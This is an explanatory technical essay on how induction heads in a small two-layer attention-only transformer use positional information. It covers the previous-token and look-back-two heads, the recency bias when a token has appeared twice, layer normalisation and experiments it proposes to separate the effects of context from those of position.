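# Position and recency in the induction heads of small attention-only transformers

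## What is an induction head, and where does it get information about position?

An induction head is a component of a transformer language model that continues repeated patterns. When the current token has occurred earlier in the text, the head attends to the token that followed it last time and makes the model more likely to output that token again. For example, if a story has introduced a character called Marta Kowalska, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Kowalska" after the next "Marta". It can do this even for names that never occurred in training. Researchers write the pattern as [A][B] … [A] → [B], where [A] and [B] stand for any two tokens.

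The name "induction head" comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They wanted transformers small enough to reverse-engineer, so they studied attention-only transformers, which lack the feed-forward layers (MLPs) that normally sit between attention layers, and used at most two layers. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training and argued that induction heads may supply most of a model's in-context learning, which is its ability to predict later tokens better by using earlier ones. They rate their evidence for this as strong and causal in small attention-only models, but only medium and correlational in large ones.

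In one well-studied two-layer model, the induction head attends slightly more to later tokens than to earlier ones, even though the rule [A][B] … [A] → [B] does not depend on where [A][B] occurred in the text. On random text, this difference remains after the positional embeddings are removed. To see how that could happen, one has to know what an attention head computes and how position can enter the computation.

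### What one attention head computes

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a learned vector of hundreds of numbers. At each position in the sequence, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which starts from the embedding and to which every head adds its output. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets heads in later layers read what heads in earlier layers wrote. Each head often works in just 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream has hundreds or more, so different heads can write in different directions without overwriting one another.

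What a head does is move information between positions. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. The head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

The query belongs to the token that is doing the attending, the key to a token it might attend to. Their dot product, divided by the square root of the head's dimension $d$, is the attention score:

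$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

A softmax turns the scores into attention weights, and the head uses these to average the values, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the stream at position $i$:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

The restriction $j \le i$ is the causal mask. A token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, because the model is trained to predict the next token.

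The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 3 to every score in a row changes nothing. Each weight is a share of the total, so it also depends on the number of tokens in the row. A token whose score is 5 higher than all the others gets about 94% of the attention against ten competitors, but only about 13% against a thousand. Because the weights in a row must sum to 1, a head cannot give zero attention to every token. Heads with no good target usually put their attention on the first token, which is one reason for placing a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token there.

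Most transformers apply layer normalisation whenever a layer reads from the residual stream. This subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift to each coordinate. All of these steps except the division are linear, and an analyst can fold them into the neighbouring weight matrices. The division makes the head's input insensitive to the vector's overall length, so doubling $x_i$ leaves the result unchanged, but it preserves the relative sizes of the vector's components. If a vector is the sum of an embedding and the output of some head, and that output is half as long at one position as at another, the two normalised vectors still differ. Elhage and colleagues leave layer normalisation out of their analysis because it merges into adjacent weights "up to a variable scaling". That is a fair simplification for describing how the circuit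 finds a match, but the variable scaling could matter a good deal for a question about small differences between positions.

### How the circuit finds a match

An example sequence has BOS at position 0, [A] at position 2, [B] at position 3, random tokens after that, and [A] again at position 12. The induction circuit needs two heads, one in each layer.

A previous-token head in the first layer acts at every position. At position 3, its query gives by far the highest score to the key at position 2. The head takes the value at position 2, which carries the identity of [A], and writes it into the residual stream at position 3. The stream there now holds, separately, the information that the current token is [B] and that the previous token was [A].

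In the second layer the induction head forms a query at position 12 from the embedding of [A]. It forms its keys mainly from the records that the previous-token head has left behind. At position 3 the query for [A] meets a record of [A], and the score is high. Elsewhere the record holds some other token and the score is low. Writing $t_A$ for the embedding of [A], and marking the matrices of the previous-token head with a prime, the part of the score that does the matching is

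$$(W_Q\, t_A) \cdot (W_K\, W_O'\, W_V'\, t_A)$$

with the scaling and layer normalisation left out. Neither position 3 nor position 12 appears in this expression, and neither does [B]. The head then reads the value at position 3, which carries the identity of [B], and writes it into the stream at position 12, where the final layer of the model turns it into a higher probability for [B].

*Induction heads*, an illustrated walkthrough of the circuit, calls this arrangement K-composition: the output of an early head becomes part of the keys of a later one. (An alternative works through the queries and shifts positions instead, and it seems to form less readily.)

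A single layer cannot do this. All the heads in a layer read the same stream, so in a one-layer model the key at position 3 depends only on [B] and its position. It contains no information about [A], so the query at position 12 has nothing to match. Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads develop only in models with at least two attention layers. A one-layer model can learn fixed associations of the form "if X occurred earlier and the current token is Y, then Z is more likely". These work for combinations that were common in training, whereas an induction head handles any [A] and [B].

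*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studies a model small enough that the whole mechanism is visible in its weights. The model has two attention layers with one head each, a vocabulary of 32 tokens and 32 positions, and its task is to recall the label that went with a given item earlier in the sequence. After training, the first layer's weights link each position to the one before it, and the second layer's weights link a token to the positions that have retrieved that same token. The paper also proves that in a further simplified version, under assumptions that include starting from zero weights, training can change only 19 quantities. Only three of these ended up large: one makes each label attend to the item before it, one matches the query against the retrieved item, and one outputs the label. Several of the other 16 would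 have let the second layer take position into account, but they stayed close to zero. This is limited evidence about how induction heads treat position, because the simplified task gives the query item no positional embedding and asks about an item with one correct label. Preferring a later match to an earlier one would not have improved the model's answers.

In larger models, where reading the weights is much harder, induction heads can be recognised by their behaviour, which is how Olsson and colleagues define them. They feed the model a random sequence of tokens followed by a copy of that sequence. They call a head an induction head if it attends to the token that came after the current token's earlier occurrence and raises that token's probability. Using random tokens rules out heads that merely attend to words that would plausibly come next anyway.

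### Where position can enter

The matching term above does not depend on position, but the first step of the circuit does. To attend to the previous token, a head needs information about which token that is. Most models supply this information explicitly. The settings described in *Hooked Transformer Config*, from TransformerLens, a widely used library for studying the internals of language models, include the common methods.

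In the "standard" scheme, which GPT-2 uses, the model learns a vector for each position and adds it to the token's embedding at the start: $x_i = t_i + p_i$. The residual stream then contains positional information, which queries, keys and values in any layer can use. A head can also copy one token's positional information to another token.

Other schemes keep position out of the residual stream. The library's "shortformer" scheme adds the positional vector only to the input of the queries and keys, so $k_i = W_K(x_i + p_i)$ while the value remains $W_V x_i$. Rotary embeddings rotate the queries and keys by amounts that depend on position. Under either scheme, position can affect which tokens a head attends to, but the values it copies contain no positional vector.

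The causal mask provides information about position as a side effect. A token at position 3 can attend to four tokens, including itself, while a token at position 40 can attend to forty-one. A head that scored all available tokens equally would put a quarter of its attention on BOS from position 3 and a forty-first from position 40, so its output would differ even without a positional embedding. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, treat masks as directed graphs and conclude that causal masking inherently biases attention by position.

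These sources can also combine. A first-layer head can take positional information from any of them, convert it to a new form and write it to the residual stream, where a second-layer head reads it as part of its keys. Deleting a model's positional embeddings therefore does not remove all its positional information.

### The model behind most of the evidence

Most of the measurements come from three blog posts on the same small model: *'Recency bias' in an induction head*, *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* and *Induction head circuits for longer sequences*. The model is the two-layer attention-only transformer that comes with TransformerLens. Neel Nanda, who wrote the library, trained it as one of twelve toy models with one to four layers. According to TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, its residual stream is 512 wide, and it was trained on 22 billion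 tokens, 80% of them web text and 20% Python code. Every training sequence began with a BOS token, and according to the notebook, the model will probably break without one.

The first layer has eight heads, and so does the second, because the library uses one head-count setting for the whole model. Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so L0H3 is head 3 of the first layer and L1H6 is head 6 of the second. According to the notebook, training inputs run to more than 1,000 tokens. Many of the experiments on the induction head use sequences of a dozen tokens, and the longest sequence in the recency post has 48, so they cover only the beginning of the range a model of this kind is trained on.

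Everything that follows depends on whether the model uses layer normalisation and standard positional embeddings. Both are the library's defaults, but the notebook's entry for the toy models mentions neither. The recency post gives indirect evidence for standard positional embeddings when it remarks that the positional embeddings "appear to be deleted by Layer 0", since a layer can delete only what is already in the stream. It is reasonable to assume that the model follows both defaults, but for layer normalisation this is only an assumption.

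L0H3 is the previous-token head. The post on that head reports runs of the model on random tokens with only the positional embeddings, with only the token embeddings, and with both. With position alone, L0H3 puts nearly all its attention on the previous token. With token embeddings alone, every ordinary token gets about the same score and BOS gets a higher one, so BOS gets all the attention after the softmax. With both, attention divides mainly between the previous token and BOS, with about 0.07 each for the current token and the one two back. The head therefore attends to the previous token less sharply than in the textbook circuit, and its preference for that token comes entirely from the positional embeddings.

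L0H0, the look-back-two head, spreads its attention even more widely. With positional embeddings alone, it gives about 0.59 of its attention to the token two back, 0.28 to the previous token and 0.10 to the token three back. Token embeddings flatten this distribution further, so the head takes roughly a weighted average over the last four or five tokens.

L1H6 is the induction head, and it draws on both. The post on longer sequences tested this with patterns such as [A][X][B] … [C][X][D] … [A][X], where [X] alone cannot decide between [B] and [D]. The model gave [B] an average probability of 0.065 and [D] 0.013, so it must also use the token before [X]. The advantage shrank as the shared middle part grew, to 0.052 against 0.044 for patterns of five tokens. At six tokens the model could no longer distinguish the two, with 0.047 against 0.049. That limit is consistent with how far back L0H0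 reaches. The post then used activation patching to find which heads were responsible, replacing each head's activations with those from a run with one token changed and measuring how far the prediction moved. L1H6 mattered at every length from two to five. L0H3 and L0H0 both mattered at length three, and L0H0 was the most important first-layer head at lengths four and five.

So L1H6 responds to the token just before a candidate, but similar surroundings also raise the score. Any comparison between an earlier and a later match has to keep those surroundings equal or random. Otherwise, a difference in context could be mistaken for a difference in position.

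### What "position-independent" can mean

The statement that an induction head is position-independent can stand for quite different claims, and evidence for one of them is often not evidence for another.

It may mean that the head finds a match at any distance. The token after an earlier [A] then scores higher than the non-matching tokens whether it is five places back or five hundred. This is best understood as a claim about scores, because the weight on a match falls as the context grows, even when its score stays the same. The usual test does not establish this claim because it checks only one distance. To detect induction heads, the TransformerLens notebook repeats a string of 50 random tokens and averages the attention from each token in the second copy to the token 49 places back.

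"The induction head does not depend on positional embeddings" may also mean that some behaviour survives when they are removed. In the studied model, the tilt towards later tokens survives on random text, but finding matches very likely does not, so the claim is probably false of copying. Without positional embeddings, L0H3 attends to BOS instead of the previous token, so L1H6 lacks the record it needs at [B] unless another head writes it.

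Or it may mean that all matches get equal weight, so that if [A] has occurred twice, followed once by [B] and once by [C], the head divides its attention evenly between the two. This is a much stricter requirement than finding both matches. Suppose a head gives non-matching tokens a score of 0, an earlier match 5 and a later match 5.2, where the extra 0.2 comes from the causal mask. With ten non-matching tokens in the row, the earlier match gets 44% of the attention and the later one 53%. The head finds both matches easily, but it gives the later one about a fifth more attention, even though positional embeddings play no part in that preference.

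The numbers are invented, but they show how little it takes to make the weights unequal. The circuit drawn above would give equal weight if the previous-token head attended only to the previous token and the induction head's keys contained only the resulting record. But the previous-token head, L0H3, also attends to BOS and to other tokens nearby. The keys of the induction head, L1H6, come from a stream that also holds the token's own embedding and the output of seven other heads, and some of those outputs change systematically with the number of preceding tokens.

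## When a token has appeared twice, which continuation does the head favour?

*'Recency bias' in an induction head* tests what the two-layer model predicts when [A] has occurred twice, followed once by [B] and once by [C]. The post has no byline or date, but its author is almost certainly Eoin Farrell, because the same website has *Experiments with an alternative method to promote sparsity in sparse autoencoders*, which Farrell also published on the forum LessWrong.

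### Two continuations in competition

The test sequences have 13 tokens, at positions 0 to 12. BOS is always at position 0, the pair [A][B] at positions 2 and 3, and the final [A] at position 12. The pair [A][C] starts at positions 4 and 5, directly after [B], and shifts one place at a time until it reaches positions 10 and 11, directly before the final [A]. Random tokens, all different, fill the remaining places. This gives seven arrangements, and Farrell averaged the results for each one over 2,000 random samples.

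[B] and [C] are random tokens too, so on average neither is a more plausible continuation. A consistent difference in their probabilities must come from their positions in the sequence or the tokens around them, and the textbook circuit would produce no such difference.

The model favours the later continuation, [C], only when the second [A] is close to the final one. When the second [A] is at positions 4 to 7, the model gives [B] and [C] roughly equal probabilities. From position 8 onwards, when the second [A] is within four tokens of the final one, [C] becomes considerably more likely, while the probability of [B] hardly changes.

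The attention of L1H6, the induction head, changes in the same direction. In every arrangement the final [A] attends to [B]. It also attends to [C], more strongly the closer [C] is. But even in the last arrangement, where [C] comes immediately before the final [A], [C] gets only slightly more attention than [B].

A slight difference in attention goes with a considerable difference in probability because a second-layer head writes almost directly to the logits, the raw scores that a final softmax turns into next-token probabilities. The logit of [C] rises roughly in proportion to the attention on [C], so its probability rises exponentially. *Induction head circuits for longer sequences* reports that in the sequence [A][B][C][D][A], where only [B] is a match, the logit of [B] is on average 6.13 higher than that of [D].

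Suppose two competing matches each get 20% of the attention, and this share adds 6 logits to each continuation. If the share of [C] rises to 21.6%, its logit rises by about 0.5 and its probability by about 60%. The share of [B] falls only to 19.6%, which lowers its probability by about a tenth. The 20% is invented, but the example shows that the three observations are compatible: slightly more attention to [C], a much higher probability for [C], and little change for [B].

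The sequence [A][B][C][D][A] is also a useful control. [D] comes just before the final [A], as [C] does in the last of the seven arrangements, but [D] does not immediately follow an earlier [A]. Its average probability is 0.001, compared with 0.064 for [B], so recency alone does not make a token likely. Recency could still add to the effect of a match. A bonus of half a logit would hardly show at a probability of 0.001, but it would raise a probability of 0.05 to about 0.08.

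The model sometimes favours the continuation of the earlier match. In the three-token patterns [A][X][B] … [C][X][D] … [A][X], it preferred [B] even though [D] was three places closer to the end, so one matching token of context outweighed whatever advantage [D] got from being close.

### Attention on random text

Farrell then tested whether L1H6 attends more to recent tokens even when it has nothing to match. To do this, Farrell ran the model on sequences of random tokens and averaged the head's attention. Tokens almost never repeat in random sequences this short, so the average shows the head's baseline attention.

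The weight rises towards the more recent tokens on sequences of seven tokens, including BOS, and on sequences of 48 tokens, though the curve for the longer sequences is noisier. This tilt remains after the positional embeddings are removed. The post shows it only in plots, without a fitted slope or confidence interval.

Within one row of a single sequence, a higher weight means a higher score. Averages over many sequences are harder to interpret because weights grow exponentially with scores. The average weight at late positions could rise because every late token scores slightly higher, or because a few score much higher while the rest stay the same. A plot of average weights looks the same in both cases, but only the first would give any late match a small, dependable advantage.

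### Does the tilt explain the jump?

The post concludes that the tilt on random text "seems to satisfactorily explain" why [C] becomes more likely than [B]. The tilt is in the right direction, since it favours later tokens. But the preference for [C] appears abruptly, about four tokens from the end, whereas the tilt is gradual and extends over dozens of positions.

Suppose the head has a steady tilt, so that each step to the right raises a token's score by the same small amount, whether or not the token is a match. If [B] stays at position 3 while [C] moves from position 5 to position 11, the distance between them grows from two steps to eight, and the difference between their logits grows roughly in proportion. If [C] is twice as likely as [B] when it reaches position 11, we can estimate the ratios for the other arrangements.

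| Second [A] at position | Steps from [B] to [C] | How much likelier [C] is than [B] under a steady tilt | Result in the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.19 times | roughly equal |
| 5 | 3 | 1.30 times | roughly equal |
| 6 | 4 | 1.41 times | roughly equal |
| 7 | 5 | 1.54 times | roughly equal |
| 8 | 6 | 1.68 times | [C] likelier |
| 9 | 7 | 1.83 times | [C] likelier |
| 10 | 8 | 2.00 times | [C] likelier |

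The final ratio of two is an assumption, but with any final ratio, a steady tilt would produce five eighths of the logit difference by the fourth arrangement, where the post still describes the two probabilities as roughly equal.

Sampling error probably does not explain the mismatch. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* reports that a single match gives [B] an average probability of 0.055. Because a probability lies between 0 and 1, the standard error of that average over 2,000 samples is at most about 0.005, and probably well below that. If the competing continuations have similar probabilities, a ratio of 1.54 would be clearly visible, but one of 1.19 might not be.

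A tilt that was nearly flat up to position 8 and steep afterwards would fit better, but the post describes only a general upward trend. It suggests that first-layer heads produce weaker outputs at later positions because they average over more tokens. That would instead make the tilt steepest near the start of the sequence, because going from two tokens to four changes an average far more than going from ten to twelve.

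The seven arrangements also cannot distinguish a jump that depends on the position of [C] from one that depends on its distance from the final [A]. The final [A] never moves, so position 8 is always four tokens from the end. With the final [A] at position 20, the jump should stay at position 8 if it depends on the position of [C], and move to position 16 if it depends on the distance. A tilt that depends only on the position of the attended token can produce the first pattern but not the second.

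The 48-token runs contain the data for a more direct test. Because of the causal mask, the row of attention weights for the token at position 12 is the same whether the sequence stops there or continues to position 47, so that row is the baseline for the 13-token experiment. If a position adds the same amount to a token's score whether or not the token is a match, then the attention on [C] divided by the attention on [B] should equal the ratio of the baseline weights at the same two positions. The post does not make this comparison.

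Even that test works only if position adds to the score. Position might instead scale the part of the score that comes from matching. If a later position made every matching score 4% larger, a match that scored 5 would score 5.2, while a token with a matching score of 0 would stay at 0. The head would then favour later matches without favouring later positions on random text. So baseline attention is at best an indirect measure of how the head treats two matches.

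Better evidence comes from sequences in which both matches are present and neither is very close to the end. In the six-token patterns of *Induction head circuits for longer sequences*, where the model could no longer use the distinguishing first token, the later continuation [D] had a logit 0.14 higher on average than the earlier continuation [B]. This makes [D] about 15% more likely than [B] in a typical sequence. The average probabilities differ by only about 4%, because a few high-probability sequences dominate the averages. The logit difference is about 2% of the 6.13-logit gap between a match and a non-match. The effect of position could be slightly larger, since any remaining help from the first token would favour [B].

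In the same post, swapping the three-token patterns so that [A][X][B] came after [C][X][D] slightly raised the probability of [B], though the post gives no figure. It says the induction head's positional preference plays "a small role", a more modest claim than the one in the recency post.

A tilt this small is consistent with the first four arrangements, where the two probabilities were roughly equal, but it does not explain the jump in the last three. The jump more likely occurs because the tokens just before [C] begin to overlap with those just before the final [A], which makes [C] a better match in context as well as a later one.

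### How far the result carries

All these measurements come from one head in one model, and averages over random tokens can hide large differences between tokens. *How do induction heads actually work in transformers* reports an experiment on Neel Nanda's two-layer attention-only model. This is probably the model used for the measurements above, although the post gives its width as 256 and the TransformerLens notebook gives 512. The experiment used sequences of the form … [A][B] … [A], with ten random tokens in each gap, and measured how much higher the log-odds of [B] were than when every token except the last was shuffled.

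The post averaged this measure for each of the first 10,000 tokens in the vocabulary, over 256 sequences with the token as [A] and over another 256 with it as [B]. Induction worked for almost all of the tokens, but its strength varied greatly. The rise in the average probability of [C] could therefore come from a moderate change for most tokens or a large change for a few. Log-odds would be less sensitive to those few tokens than average probabilities are. A shuffled control for each of the seven arrangements would also show how much of the rise depends on [C] following [A].

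The sequences are also very short for this model. *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* shows that the model uses standard positional embeddings, with a learned vector for each of 1,024 positions. The vectors are longest for the earliest positions, and their length then falls before levelling off. [B] and [C] compete only within the first 13 positions, where these vectors are least typical. The jump might be larger, smaller or absent at position 500.

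Not all induction heads share this preference. In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) found that some heads in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B favoured the last repetition of a phrase, some favoured the first, and others favoured all repetitions about equally.

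## Does finding the earlier occurrence depend on where it was?

The jump near the end of the test sequences looks more like an effect of context than of position, so it matters how L1H6 recognises a match. A two-layer transformer can either copy the position of the earlier occurrence and step forward by one, or compare the current token with a record of what came before each token. The studied model appears to compare tokens, which makes the search itself independent of position, though the model still needs position to write the record.

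### Two circuits that do the same job

Take the earlier example, with [A] at position 2, [B] at position 3 and [A] again at position 12.

A set of exercises from Transformer Circuits, the website that published Elhage and colleagues' paper, explains the position-shifting method under the name "pointer arithmetic". In the first layer, a head at position 12 attends to the earlier copy of the current token at position 2 and copies its positional embedding, not the token. In the second layer, another head shifts this embedding forward by one position and uses the result as its query. The keys are the positional embeddings of the earlier tokens, so the head attends to position 3 and copies [B].

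The shift works only if one fixed matrix can turn the embedding of any position into the embedding of the next. The exercises assume embeddings made of sine and cosine waves, which have this property. Write one pair of coordinates as $p_n = (\cos \alpha n, \sin \alpha n)$ and let $R$ be a rotation through the angle $\alpha$. If the earlier [A] was at position $m$, the score for position $j$ is

$$(R\,p_m)\cdot p_j = \cos\big(\alpha(j - m - 1)\big)$$

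This score is largest at $j = m+1$ for every $m$. A single pair is not enough, because its scores repeat and the target's neighbours can score almost as high as the target. If the scores repeat every 100 positions, for example, the target scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998. Using several pairs with different values of $\alpha$ solves both problems.

Repeated occurrences are harder to handle. If [A] occurred at positions 2 and 8, the first-layer head copies the average of their positional embeddings. In the slowly rotating pairs, this average points to position 5, halfway between them, so the query, shifted by one, favours position 6, where there is no match. Only the faster pairs can distinguish the two matches.

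The predecessor-matching method is the textbook circuit described earlier. Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, set the two circuits side by side:

| | Position-shifting | Predecessor-matching |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer head attends to | an earlier copy of the current token | the previous token |
| It chooses that token by | token identity | position |
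| It copies | a position | a token identity |
| Second-layer query | the copied position, plus one | the current token |
| Second-layer keys | positions | records of the previous token |

*Birth of a Transformer* (2023) describes the same split of predecessor-matching between layers. The second layer's part does not depend on how far back the record is, as the formula for the matching score showed.

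In *How Transformers Get Rich*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) prove that two layers with one head each are enough to find the earlier occurrence wherever it was. In their construction, the first layer's attention scores depend only on position. They fall by a fixed amount $p$ with each step back from the previous token, and the mask excludes the current token, so the previous token gets at least $1 - e^{-p}$ of the attention, which is 99.3% when $p = 5$. The second layer has no positional term. The error shrinks in proportion to $e^{-p}$ and does not grow with the length of the sequence.

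That error is the distance from an ideal induction head, which Wang and colleagues define by a formula that weights every earlier occurrence of a token equally. The proof shows that a transformer can treat all matches equally, but not that training will produce one that does.

The studied model could in principle use either predecessor-matching or position-shifting, because its positional embeddings are in the residual stream. A model with rotary embeddings could not use position-shifting. The evidence that the studied model uses predecessor-matching is circumstantial but fairly good. L0H3 is a previous-token head, which a position-shifting circuit does not need. Position-shifting would also need positional information in the second layer's keys, but Farrell remarks that the positional embeddings seem to be gone by then.

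A more direct check would split L1H6's attention scores into the parts that come from token embeddings, positional embeddings and each first-layer head. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) does this for masked diffusion language models. These models fill in hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one, so the token at the position being filled cannot supply the query. For the induction heads that continue a pattern from left to right, the first-layer previous-token head contributed most on both the query side and the key side. The same calculation for L1H6 would show how much, if at all, positional terms help it find a match.

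### Writing the record takes position

On random text, L0H3 can identify the previous token only by its position. In Farrell's plots of the head's scores before the softmax, positional embeddings alone give position 7 the highest score for a token at position 8. Positions 6 and 8 come next, with roughly equal scores, and the rest are much lower.

With both token and positional embeddings present, the peak at position 7 is lower than with positional embeddings alone. The most likely reason is layer normalisation, which rescales the sum of the two embeddings to a fixed length and so makes the positional part smaller than it would be alone. Without this rescaling, the peak should stay about as high, because the token embeddings add about the same score to every ordinary token and the terms that mix tokens with positions should roughly average out over random tokens.

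If the two embeddings have equal length and are at right angles, normalisation shrinks the positional part by a factor of √2 in both the query's input and the key's, which halves the positional score. Halving the scores replaces each ratio between attention weights with its square root. For L0H0, the look-back-two head, the ratio between two tokens back and three tokens back would fall from about 6 to about 2.4. Farrell finds this kind of flattening in both heads, which is some evidence that the model uses layer normalisation, as one would expect from the library's defaults.

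L0H3 has to attend to the previous position from anywhere in the sequence, using the same query and key matrices. A rotation backwards by one step would do this. In *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model*, Farrell projects the embeddings onto their two main directions of variation and finds that they look like a helix. The dot product between two positions first falls as they move apart and then oscillates, as one would expect of points on a helix. *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, by Adam Yedidia, had already reported this shape in GPT-2.

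The position embeddings have to curve for a head to attend to the previous token, because the score must peak in the middle of the sequence, at a point that moves with the current token. If the embeddings lay on a straight line, with each position a fixed step further along, the score from any given token would rise or fall steadily with position, and the highest score would always be at one end of the sequence.

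Farrell presumes that the helix and the attention heads are linked. Multiplying the positional embeddings by L0H3's query and key matrices would test this by showing whether the resulting queries and keys are one step out of phase. The last embedding, at position 1023, lies near the centre of the helix instead of on it. Farrell suggests this may be because no later token attends to it. That position probably also has no next token to predict in training, in which case nothing in training would have shaped its embedding.

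### The failure at position 0

The other embedding that does not fit is at position 0. Its dot products with nearby positions are small and negative, while those between other neighbouring positions are positive. With positional embeddings alone, L0H3 cannot attend from position 1 to position 0.

Farrell tested whether this affects induction by comparing sequences with and without BOS. In normal sequences, which have BOS at position 0 and the first [A][B] at positions 1 and 2, the model gives [B] an average probability of 0.055 after the final [A]. Without BOS, the sequence starts with [A] at position 0. The probability of [B] falls to 7.2 × 10⁻⁶, more than 7,000 times lower, and L1H6 no longer attends to [B] in the usual way.

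L0H3's attention on ordinary sequences looks normal once token embeddings are included, so Farrell does not attribute the problem to L0H3 failing to attend to position 0. The fault could be in the values L0H3 copies from position 0, or in the queries and keys of L1H6. Farrell thinks the most likely cause is that every training sequence began with BOS, so the model was never trained without it.

The size of the drop also suggests that a missed match isn't the only problem. In Farrell's other experiments, a token that had appeared in the context but wasn't a match still got an average probability of 0.001, over a hundred times what [B] gets here.

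The experiment both removes BOS and puts [A] at an unusual position. Starting the sequence with a random token, followed by [A][B], would test the absence of BOS alone. Another test would omit BOS but number the positions from 1, so that [A] gets an ordinary positional embedding. If induction then returned, the embedding at position 0 would have caused the failure.

The problem does not arise in normal use, because BOS occupies position 0. But it is an exception to the claim that the head can find an earlier occurrence anywhere, and someone who tests the head without BOS could easily mistake this failure for a general dependence on position.

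### Matching more than one token

The textbook circuit records a single token at each position. L1H6 can match longer patterns because L0H0 adds a blurred record of the last four or five tokens. In *Induction head circuits for longer sequences*, Farrell proposes that this record enters both the query and the keys. The query then holds the current token and an average of the tokens before it, and each key holds the previous token and a similar average. The attention score increases as the averages have more in common.

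In the test patterns described earlier, such as [A][X][B] … [C][X][D] … [A][X], only the first token of the final group indicates whether [B] or [D] should come next. Each extra shared token puts that first token further back. The distances in the table come from the layout of the sequences, and the ratios are calculated from the logit differences.

| Pattern length | [A] lies this far before the final token | [A] lies this far before [B] | Mean logit of [B] minus [D] | [B] compared with [D] in a typical sequence |
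|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 (it is the final token) | 1 | 6.13 | about 460 times as likely |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.65 | 14 times |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 1.37 | 3.9 times |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 0.32 | 1.4 times |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | −0.14 | 0.87 times |

The decline fits L0H0's attention pattern. At length 3, [A] is two tokens before [B], the distance at which L0H0's attention peaks. At length 5, [A] is four tokens before [B], and L0H0 gives it little weight.

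The activation patching results are also consistent with this. L0H3 matters at length 3, where the deciding [A] comes just before the final token. At lengths 4 and 5, where [A] is two or three tokens back, L0H0 becomes the more important head.

But the patching tests only the part of the proposal about the query. Farrell created the comparison run by replacing the last [A], which comes after both [B] and [D], with [C]. Because of the causal mask, the first layer computes the same things at [B] and [D] in both runs, so patching a first-layer head can affect only the query. It is plausible that L0H0 also shapes the keys, since L0H3 records mainly the previous token, but this is still an inference. Changing the [A] before [B] instead would test it.

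An average does not preserve the order of its tokens. To test whether order matters, Farrell built sequences in which the final token, [X1], had occurred four times before, twice followed by [B] and twice by [X2]. The tokens just before [B] were [A][X2][X1], and the sequence ended with the same three tokens in a different order, [X2][A][X1]. The model's logit for [B] was still 5.61 higher than its logit for [X2]. Farrell does not regard this as conclusive. The model may instead have given [X2] a lower logit because [X2] had appeared only two tokens earlier.

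Wang and colleagues' construction for longer matches keeps the tokens in order. It assigns first-layer heads to separate distances, so the second layer can compare the two tokens one back, the two tokens two back, and so on. Longer patterns therefore need more heads. L0H0 covers several distances by itself, but it blurs them together.

### Overlapping contexts near the final token

Shared context could produce the short-range jump without any preference for later positions, because L0H0 averages over multiple tokens. When [C] is close enough to the final [A], L0H0's averages at the two positions include some of the same tokens, which makes the key and the query more similar.

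With a window of four tokens, the two averages first share a token when the second [A] is at position 8, and they share three tokens when it is at position 10. With a window of five, the overlap starts one position earlier. The observed gain starts at position 8. [B] stays at position 3, which is too far back to share any tokens with the window at the end. This would explain why the score for [B] does not rise.

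This is an inference from two separate sets of results, and no published experiment tests it. It also depends on how widely L0H0 spreads its attention when both embeddings are present. With the weights that positional embeddings alone produce, the overlap between the two averages (the sum, over shared tokens, of the product of each token's two weights) is about 0.22 when the second [A] is at position 10, 0.03 at position 9 and almost nothing at position 8. A gain from position 8 onwards would require a flatter distribution. Token embeddings do flatten it, but the post gives no figures for the combined weights.

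Ji-An and colleagues compare induction heads with the contextual maintenance and retrieval model, which psychologists use to explain the order in which people recall a list of words. The model keeps a running context, $t_i = \rho\, t_{i-1} + \beta f_i$, where $f_i$ stands for the current word. If all words are different and unrelated, the similarity between two contexts $k$ words apart is $\rho^k$. With $\beta = 0.7$, a value at which the model's recall is much like people's, $\rho$ is about 0.71, so the similarity is 0.71 for neighbouring words and 0.26 for words four apart. An averaging head likewise makes nearby positions resemble each other, although L0H0's window ends more sharply.

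Ablating L0H0 and repeating the seven arrangements would test whether overlap causes the jump. If it does, [C] should lose most of its advantage in the last three. A weaker jump would still need careful interpretation, because removing a head also changes the layer normalisation for everything else in the stream. Replacing L0H0's output with its average over many random sequences would disturb the model less than setting it to zero.

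A second test changes the text instead of the model. In the arrangement with [C] at position 11, one could lengthen the sequence and put the same few tokens before the first [A][B] as before [A][C]. The context before [B] would then overlap with the final context as much as the context before [C] does. If the model still preferred [C], overlap would not be the reason.

Overlap could also raise attention on recent tokens that are not matches, since they too share context with the final token. But this effect should reach only the last four or five positions, so it cannot explain the gentler tilt that Farrell found across 48 random tokens, most of which are too far back to share that context.

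### How much the simple circuit explains

There are reasons to doubt that the rule [A][B] … [A] → [B] works exactly for all tokens, as it is supposed to. At [B], the residual stream has to hold both [B] and the record of [A]. If the studied model's eight heads divide its 512-dimensional stream equally, L1H6 has 64 dimensions to represent which of many thousands of tokens it is carrying.

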